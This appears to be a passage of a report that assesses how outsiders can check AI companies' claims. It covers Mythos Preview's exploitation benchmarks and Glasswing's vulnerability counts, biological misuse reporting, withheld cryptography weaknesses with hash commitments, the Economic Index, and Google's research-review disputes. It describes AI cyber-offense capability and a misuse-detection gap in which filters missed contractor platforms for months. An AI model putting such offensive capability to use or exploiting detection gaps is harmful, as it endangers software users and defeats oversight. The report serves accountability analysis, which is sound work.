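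The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Anthropic had claimed success against widely used software, not against well-guarded companies, but news of a model too dangerous to release could easily lead readers to think it could break into those companies too.

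Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of this disagreement to confusion between versions. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to distinguish between the best models.

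Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The size of the jump is quite uncertain, but even the low end supports Anthropic's claim that there was one. One of the four tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own, so the index is not wholly independent of the company.

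The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. These increases can't be attributed to the new model alone, because Project Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching. Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. A fair test would give the new and older models equal budgets and the same code, but no public study had done this.

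Individual projects reported mixed results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools the project had used before. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

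Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. This could be very useful because people have to check what the models find, though it is less exciting than a large improvement in finding flaws.

### Counting repairs

In November, the security firm VulnCheck examined the results using Anthropic's public ledger, which lists flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them.

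VulnCheck also compared the repairs with Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings, which makes the repair record look much worse, but most of those findings were only candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. Nobody can expect maintainers to have repaired flaws that no human has confirmed. For the same reason, Anthropic shouldn't get credit for 37,966 discoveries, and the 94.2 percent rate may not apply to the roughly 31,600 candidates that reviewers hadn't checked.

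VulnCheck questioned that rate because Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Counting duplicates as valid is defensible because they can be real flaws, but they add nothing to what defenders already knew.

The ledger also leaves out much of the project. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own products, and outsiders can't see how many they fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found that part of it was right and part misread the numbers. By the end of November, Anthropic had counted 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 open-source findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about 12 percent, which is higher than VulnCheck's figure but still low.

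In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it could find flaws much faster than people could check them. Its new service offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. VulnCheck complained that this moves the work of checking onto the maintainers, and noted that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received. That is a much higher share than a 94.2 percent success rate would suggest, although one project's experience may not be typical.

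The slow repairs weaken Anthropic's case for the restricted release, which depended on defenders using their head start to fix the flaws, but not its claim that the flaws exist. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. A shorter deadline would make sense if attackers had better AI, but maintainers who can't keep up with the present deadline will find the new one hard to meet.

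Anthropic's April warning held up well on exploiting software flaws and less clearly on finding them. Its prediction that general release would have been dangerous is much harder to judge. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. This could mean that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, or that restricting the model and reporting the flaws privately had worked. Epoch AI thought wide access to such abilities would force everyone to patch software much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

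### Attempted biological misuse

Outsiders have even less evidence to check in Anthropic's September 2026 account of attempts to misuse its models for biological harm. The evidence is in private conversations on the company's servers, and publishing enough of them to prove the danger could help the next person who tries. Once a software flaw is repaired, others can inspect the old code and the repair, but no later repair makes the details of these conversations safe to release.

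Even someone with the full conversation might struggle to judge it, because a student, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask some of the same questions. The company has to infer what the user intended. The number of attempts it reports also depends on how well it detects them. Anthropic's filters had missed its contractors' platforms for eleven months, so a count of detected attempts would be a poor measure of how many people had tried.

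Readers can check whether a company's account is consistent and whether it distinguishes a request from real progress towards a weapon, but they would need access to confidential records to check the underlying events. A specialist group with that access could check the events for them, as SecureBio did for the biological ratings in the February Risk Report.

### The joint statement on cryptography

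Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private online. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results openly because neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily verify a complete attack by running the code. A subtler improvement may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to check that the proof establishes the right claim.

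On 30 November Anthropic released four more papers, about the "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. One described a theoretical attack on two of the standards, and the other three supported the security of that type of cryptography. Rumours had spread for two weeks that an AI had secretly broken widely used encryption. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the papers showed no immediate threat.

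Two days later, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, announced in a joint statement with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries, affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards. The same day, eight companies endorsed this advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), without mentioning that any of them had made the discoveries.

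Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves on 5 December. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always been present in the mathematics itself, did not affect the American post-quantum standards, were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

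The companies withheld almost everything else, including which algorithms were affected, whether they had found the same weakness or different ones, their methods, and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the discoveries merely weaken some cryptography or break it completely. That is probably the most important thing for a bank to know when deciding how quickly to replace its systems.

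### Who has confirmed the discovery

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supplied the best outside confirmation, two days before the companies spoke. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and that it concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

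This is considerably better evidence than the companies' word alone, because the British agency has its own cryptographers and no AI model to sell. But the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't say what checks he based his judgement on. The American and British statements could therefore rest on the same analysis.

On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) takes these results to be the published papers, and finds no indication that NIST had seen the secret findings. If so, NIST's statement is not further confirmation, and nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies has publicly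 backed the claim that the new standards are unaffected.

Experts guessed at what had been withheld. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recounts that the head of Cloudflare, an internet security company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that two main families of current encryption were affected, including RSA, which the *Financial Times* had reported to be safe. The companies' statement did not settle the matter. Soghoian also worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and cause failures.

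Secrecy has a drawback even when nobody is hiding an embarrassing result. The companies could reasonably answer that naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. Maintainers can often fix a software bug within weeks, but replacing a common form of encryption takes years, so users would be at risk for much longer after publication. However, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of outside experts, had urged AI companies on 30 November to share what they tried and which systems resisted attack. It was responding to Anthropic's published papers, but the advice applies here too, since a list of failed attacks would reassure people about the systems that survived.

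The companies' own plans provide some indirect evidence that the weaknesses are serious. Both said they would finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and their critical systems sooner. This is expensive, and they would be unlikely to do it if they thought the weaknesses were trivial. The plans are weaker evidence that the problem is urgent for others, because AI companies hold secrets that foreign intelligence agencies badly want. Reviery also points out that readers can't check whether the companies meet the date.

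It is also unclear who now controls what the public will learn. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed that any future work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at the findings. Under such rules, the government could block a result even if a company's researchers and managers wanted to publish it. An intelligence agency has its own interest in secrecy, since it may want to use a weakness before others repair it.

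### Proving later what a company knew

A company can keep a finding secret and still leave proof that it had the finding on a certain date. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The calculation is easy, but nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the document. A simple commitment looks like this:

commitment = H(random string + document)

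Here H is the hash function. The company publishes the commitment today and reveals the document and the random string when it is safe. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches. Without the random string, an outsider could guess a short document. For example, if it contained only the name of an algorithm, they could hash the name of every well-known algorithm and look for a match.

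The company can't swap in a different document later, because it would need to find two documents with the same hash. Anthropic used the 224-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, so finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2^112 attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

Carlini and colleagues published 15 of these hashes with their April claims about Mythos Preview. The hashed documents were reports and demonstrations of flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software, and Anthropic promised to reveal each one once disclosure was complete. In July the post still showed only the hashes, which was consistent with the deadline for flaws reported in April. The 15 documents cover a very small part of the thousands of flaws Anthropic claimed to have found.

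A hash proves very little until the company releases the document behind it. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty". Even after release, the hash shows only that the company had the document when it published the hash, not that the document's contents are correct. A company could also publish many hashes and release only the documents that later made it look good. Anthropic's promise to release every document on its list guards against this, if Anthropic keeps it.

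Google used a more powerful method in March 2026 for research on how a future quantum computer could break a common type of encryption. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* describes publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the details behind it. Readers could immediately check that Google had a design as efficient as it claimed, whereas with a hash they would have had to wait for Google to reveal the design.

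Such a proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) showed that bugs in Google's code had allowed the security firm to forge a proof of a better result than Google's. Google fixed the code, and the forgery did not affect the company's scientific claims. The secrecy may not last. Craig Gidney, one of Google's researchers, wrote that the team had not expected the proofs to "survive the year".

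Anthropic and OpenAI included neither a hash nor a zero-knowledge proof in their December statement. They had a good reason to avoid the proof, which would have revealed the algorithm by specifying what they could break. But a hash with a random string would have revealed nothing, and each company could have used one to commit to a short description of its finding, the date of discovery and its reasons for believing the public was not in immediate danger.

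Outsiders could then have compared those reasons with what later became known. If each company had published a hash as soon as it made its discovery, before speaking to the other, the hashes could also have supported the claim that the companies worked separately. Either company could still publish a hash now, but it would prove only what the company knew on the day of publication.

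## Usage data and warnings about jobs

Evidence about jobs is much safer to publish than an attack on encryption, and Anthropic publishes a lot of it. The main source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of statistics on what people use Claude for, begun in February 2025. In the Institute's agenda, Anthropic said it would try to be "an early warning signal for significant change and disruption". Whether the Index can provide such a signal depends on how Anthropic calculates percentages from private conversations.

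### From a conversation to a percentage

Anthropic has a Claude model read a sample of conversations so that employees don't have to. The model matches each conversation to the closest task in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides occupations into nearly 20,000 tasks. It also labels how the person worked with Claude. Anthropic then publishes the totals for these labels. To protect privacy, it leaves out categories with too few users.

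Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks Claude to fix the code for his checkout page, which keeps crashing. The model would probably match this to correcting errors in software, a task O*NET lists under software developers. The conversation would then count toward "computer and mathematical" occupations, which accounted for about 37 percent of conversations in the first edition of the Index, more than any other group.

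Because the shopkeeper handed over the whole job, the model would also label the conversation automation. If he had worked through the problem with Claude step by step, the model would label it augmentation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the use on Claude's website looks like automation. The share is about three quarters on the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

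The Index classifies a task by the occupation that normally does it, whoever is asking. The shopkeeper's request therefore counts as a software developer's task, even though he isn't a developer and his request may not have taken any work away from one.

Anthropic's economists use the same data to estimate how much of the economy's work AI already affects. They count assistance half as much as automation, and tasks with very little use as zero. Using data from late 2025, they estimated 22 percent for "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), 1 percent for all others and 14 percent overall.

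Anthropic keeps changing the method behind its Economic Index. For the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the company sampled more conversations, began labelling what each one produced and published separate monthly figures for its apps and the API. These changes make the Index more useful but harder to compare with earlier editions, because a difference in the numbers may come from the new method.

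### What the totals leave out

The Index covers only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers. If many of them switched to Claude from a rival product, the Index would show a rise in AI programming even if programmers were using AI no more than before.

Usage data is also weak evidence of whether Claude did a task well. A model can judge from a transcript whether an answer looked useful, but most transcripts end before anyone knows whether the code kept working. This matters for estimates of productivity. Anthropic researchers had estimated from conversations with Claude that people worked about five times as fast on each task (a gain of 1.6 in natural logarithms). Field trials and studies of leading firms suggest that people work roughly 1.35 to 1.6 times as fast (a gain of 0.30 to 0.45). Korinek and colleagues sensibly start their model from the lower figures.

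Peter McCrory co-wrote both the study behind the higher estimate and the paper by Korinek and colleagues, but in September 2026 he was still using the more optimistic approach in public. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that he told a Harvard audience that current models and usage could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, a figure he based on how long users' tasks take. If the field trials are closer to the truth and the rest of his calculation holds, the boost would be nearer half a point.

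The Index can't show whether anyone lost a job either. If a company stops hiring junior analysts, that doesn't appear in Claude's logs, and a dismissed copywriter who asks Claude to improve her CV is counted as an AI user. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it had "lacked visibility" into Claude's effects outside user sessions. In April it had started a survey that asks people how AI is changing their work and opportunities. This helps, but a survey of Claude's users would still miss people who never used AI but whose employers replaced them with it.

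### What outsiders can re-analyse

Anyone can download the Index data from the Anthropic economists' page. Researchers can recalculate the published shares and combine them with other statistics, such as wages or employment by occupation. They can't read the underlying conversations, so they can't check whether the shopkeeper's request should count as a developer's task, or whether Claude labels automation consistently. If the classifier makes the same mistake thousands of times, the totals will be wrong, and researchers won't be able to tell from the totals alone.

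Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has also released a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, to support independent research on how people use Claude. This could help outsiders study questions that the company's economists haven't thought of or would rather avoid. But Anthropic chooses what to release, and the data covers only its own product.

A stronger check would be to let outside researchers label a random sample of conversations in a secure setting and compare their labels with Claude's. Privacy makes this difficult. Even METR's staff inside Anthropic can't see customer data.

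### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", in the words of Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). He said this could happen within one to five years. According to the critical essay *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026), he also said that unemployment could rise to 10 to 20 percent.

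The warning, read literally, covers any date from May 2026 to May 2030. It uses "could" without giving a probability, and official statistics have no standard category for entry-level white-collar jobs, so the unemployment figure is the easiest part to check. In September 2026, 赵 put the US rate at 4.1 percent, which rules out the fastest version of the forecast but not the slower ones.

Usage data does little to support the warning or to refute it. The January 2026 edition of the Index used a sample from 2 million conversations, and Axios read it as evidence that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. McCrory said much the same at Harvard in September. But Amodei's forecast could be right about 2030 even if most people now use Claude as an assistant. The high rate of automation on the API is closer to what he fears. Still, an employer who automates a task may give the worker something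 else to do, or sell more and keep everyone.

Anthropic's interviews provide better evidence on entry-level work. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews by the company's economists about how AI was changing work at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Entry-level jobs could well disappear this way, because a hiring freeze mainly hurts people who haven't started their careers. Wilmers and colleagues found a shift away from junior technical hiring at Anthropic itself, where hiring managers increasingly wanted autonomy and judgement, which are hard for a beginner to demonstrate.

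These interviews support the direction of Amodei's warning but not its size. Claude's customers are not typical employers, and managers may attribute a hiring freeze to AI because that reflects better on them than weak sales would.

Anthropic has been more cautious than its chief executive. In June 2026 it pledged $350 million to help address AI's economic effects and published a policy framework. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* quotes the company as writing of "some amount of displacement, though we cannot say how much". Anthropic's data support that wording much better than the chief executive's "half".

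### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the Institute published "Scenarios for our economic future", a website that lets visitors enter their own assumptions about AI and see what those assumptions would mean for the US economy. In the model behind it, Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a collection of tasks and assume that AI directly affects only cognitive occupations. Electricians and builders feel the effects indirectly, as demand for their work rises and displaced office workers look for new jobs.

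The effect on productivity depends mainly on how many tasks AI can affect, how often people actually use it for them and how much it helps. A simple formula comes close to the model's results:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × tasks affected × actual use × gain per task

In the "substantial" scenario, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 3.2 percent, by 2030. The full model gives 3.1 percent. Productivity here means output from the same amount of labour and capital. GDP rises by 8.3 percent because AI also makes investment more profitable, so businesses add capital.

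Unemployment depends on how quickly other occupations can absorb the cognitive workers that companies no longer need. In past US data, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found jobs moved to other kinds of occupation. Korinek and colleagues assume that moving becomes harder when many people try it at once. They concede that nobody can estimate this effect precisely, because AI hasn't yet displaced a large share of workers.

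| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Actual use of AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

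Only the extreme scenario produces the 10 to 20 percent unemployment that Amodei warned about. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and creates no new tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that this scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement and rapid adoption. Amodei's warning is therefore close to the most drastic case in his own economists' model, and a reader who doubts that AI will soon improve itself has good reason to doubt the unemployment figure too. The model can't test his claim about entry-level jobs, because it doesn't distinguish junior workers from senior ones.

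Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) also noted that Anthropic wasn't saying which was more likely. Omitting probabilities is reasonable for a model meant to compare assumptions, but it means that almost any growth outcome in 2030 would be consistent with what the company published.

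According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. Employment figures probably won't show this by the end of 2027, because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after that. Earlier clues would have to come from the model's inputs, such as how widely businesses use AI and how much time it saves.

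Anthropic was unusually open about criticism of the model. It invited comments from outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, whose own forecast is close to the modest scenario, and published a list of unresolved objections. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink. Some thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already too modest given the data. More than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out robots, government responses and the possibility that job losses reduce spending and lead to further losses.

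These objections don't all support the same conclusion, which suggests that Anthropic didn't choose only friendly reviewers. "When AI builds itself" would have benefited from a similar list.

### Whether Anthropic's staff see further

The Institute also surveyed the public in August 2026 and put most of the same questions to Anthropic's own employees. *The AI expectations gap* by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reports the results. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), 1,334 employees from all departments took part. Anthropic's economics page also lists what appears to be a companion piece, "Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future".

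| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less (US figure: adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 (US figure: workers) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (US figure: workers) | 28% | 75% |
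| GDP growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The typical employee's answers imply even faster growth than the extreme scenario, while the public's answers imply growth close to the substantial scenario. Yet the two groups have similar views of what AI can do today. They also reason similarly about jobs, since in both groups people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about the technology and how much it helps, rather than about economics.

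Employees may foresee AI's effects better because they use the best models every day and have watched them improve. A separate survey of 81,000 Claude users offers some support for this: according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, people who reported the largest speed-ups from AI were also more worried about losing their jobs. Most of them presumably don't work for Anthropic, so experience with AI may lead people to expect larger effects even when they have no stake in the company.

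But employees also chose to join a company that expects AI to transform the world, and many own shares in it. Their beliefs about time savings deserve particular caution. 박정환 reports that these beliefs contribute more than anything else to the gap in implied growth. METR's 2025 trial with developers showed that people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. A task that takes a quarter of the time is a fourfold speed-up, well above the gains in the field trials that Korinek and colleagues used. Anthropic's staff use newer models and tools than the people in those trials did, so some of the difference is probably real.

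The two surveys also differed in ways that may affect the gap. The public could answer "not sure", and 12 to 21 percent did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. Employees could skip questions but could not answer "not sure". Still, the public's answers seem fairly stable. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the implied growth rate rose only from 5.4 to 5.6 percent.

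Outside experts are a useful comparison because they know more than the public and mostly don't work for Anthropic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level when they were surveyed. That is far below the 75 percent that Anthropic's staff gave for their own jobs. However, the experts forecast actual use across the country, and they answered before the models of 2026 came out.

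AI experts also seem less worried about jobs than the public, so expertise alone doesn't lead people to share Amodei's alarm. In an interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed surveys in which 56 percent of US adults were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25 percent of AI experts.

Forecasts from people close to a technology can improve with practice. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares businesses' predictions of their own AI use with their actual use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than they predicted at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to their predictions. Amodei's record is more mixed. He was right that AI would write more code, but he expected it to reach 90 percent much too soon, even at his own company.

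Part of the dispute may become easier to settle within about a year, when Anthropic could compare how accurately its staff and the public forecast what AI would be able to do by 2027. Staff also forecast AI's abilities for 2030, but they gave forecasts about adoption and their own work only for 2030.

### Payroll records and labour-force surveys

The best-known independent evidence of harm to young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford. They used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, even after the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up much better.

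The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified these occupations partly with the Anthropic Economic Index. Their study shows that outsiders can make good use of the published data. Although the payroll records are independent of Anthropic, the finding isn't entirely so, because the distinction between automation and augmentation depends on Claude's labels.

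In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reached a more reassuring conclusion from the US government's monthly household survey. It found no clear disruption to the mix of occupations since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The mix had changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet were spreading through workplaces.

The Stanford and Yale results can both be right. Suppose young workers in highly exposed occupations make up 2 percent of all workers. A 13 percent fall in their employment would then reduce total employment by about 0.26 percent, even if none of them found other work. A change that small could easily go undetected in data on the whole labour market.

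Evidence from 2026 has not resolved this tension. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which is separate from the payroll study, also found falling employment among younger workers in exposed fields, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap*. But in September, Korinek and colleagues described AI's effects in overall US labour data as "relatively muted". *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, calls the implications for the labour market "not yet clear".

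Anthropic's researchers broadly accept this evidence. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (Anthropic, 2026) cites the Stanford study alongside a paper by two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory. They found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. The interviews at 58 companies fit this pattern.

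The independent evidence is much harder to reconcile with the scale of Amodei's warning. A 13 percent relative fall among the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, and AI may not have caused all of it. Technology companies, which have many of the most exposed jobs, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of this effect, but a firm that is short of money may also cut its junior posts first.

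Unemployment figures could also understate the damage to young people. They count only people who are looking for work, so a graduate who can't find a first job and returns to university isn't counted as unemployed. The employment rate for people in their early twenties, combined with data on how many are studying, would be a better way to look for the effect Amodei described.

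## Disputes over publication at Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's economists have published some findings that do not help the company. Researchers at Google and OpenAI have complained that their companies made it difficult to publish such findings. The 2020 dispute at Google is much better documented than the later one at OpenAI. Google and its researchers both put their accounts in writing, and Fortune (2020) noted that they agreed on the central fact that Google had asked the researchers to withdraw a paper.

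### The paper on large language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a twelve-person team at Google that studied AI ethics. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models. These models learn from enormous collections of writing to produce text, and today's chatbots run on them. Google already used one in its search engine.

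MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises four concerns in the draft. Training large models uses a lot of electricity, and an earlier study had estimated that one especially energy-intensive training method would emit as much carbon dioxide as five American cars over their lifetimes. Developers also collect so much text that nobody can check it properly for racist or sexist language. Money and talent go into ever larger models instead of systems that might understand language or learn from smaller, better-chosen data. Because the models write fluently, people can use their output to mislead others. The draft had 128 references and built mostly on published work, so Google was not hiding a discovery known only to the company.

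In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru said that Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told her in the week before Thanksgiving to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response to the objections and asked for a conversation. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken the authors' names off it.

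Gebru then sent a group of colleagues an angry email, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. The company's objections were in a confidential document that her manager could read to her, but she couldn't find out who had written it.

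Gebru and Google disagree about how she left. According to Data Center Dynamics, Gebru told Google that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that if Google refused that discussion she would resign after a suitable interval. Google replied that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her email. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. Both accounts are partly right, since Gebru had offered to leave on a date to be negotiated and Google chose the date itself.

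In his email, which Platformer also printed, Dean objected that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He also said that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

Google's complaint about the deadline is reasonable, because telling the policy staff about a planned paper doesn't give reviewers time to read it. Its complaint about missing research is weaker. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft mentioned several attempts to reduce the models' costs and measure their bias, but argued that they weren't enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If the references were the real problem, Google could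 have asked for more of them, and Bender said she was open to suggestions.

Kacholia's other option, removing the names, would have let the same claims reach the public, with whatever gaps they had, but readers would not have known that Google's own experts were making them. Google might reasonably have wanted to keep its name off work it considered poor, but removing the names would have taken away what made the paper most credible.

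More than 2,600 Google employees signed a petition against her dismissal. Dean later apologised for how he had handled her exit, and Google promised changes that included grading executives on diversity goals, according to NDTV. Google could not keep the paper from the public, partly because Bender had university tenure and gave reporters a copy. The paper came out the following March.

### The review of "sensitive topics"

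Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had tightened its control over research more generally. The story, which Business Recorder reprinted as *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), drew on internal documents and interviews with researchers. Employees said a new review of "sensitive topics" had begun that June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. The sensitive topics also included the oil industry, China, Covid-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

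Reuters found three papers in which Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. One was about software that recommends videos and other content. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", while adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had expressed concern that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead said that they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube.

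The changes to the other two papers were smaller. One softened a statement that Google Translate was making mistakes. The other showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, and the authors removed a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law. But Google published the main result, which was unflattering to companies that train such models.

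The recommendation paper is the most worrying of the three. The published sentence may be true, since a system that can promote disinformation can also promote accurate information. But a reader who saw only that sentence would get almost the opposite of the authors' concern, and would have no way of knowing that the text had been changed.

Reuters couldn't determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That number makes a general ban on criticism implausible, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about edits, since Google could still have softened the papers that mention its products.

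### DeepMind's publication rules

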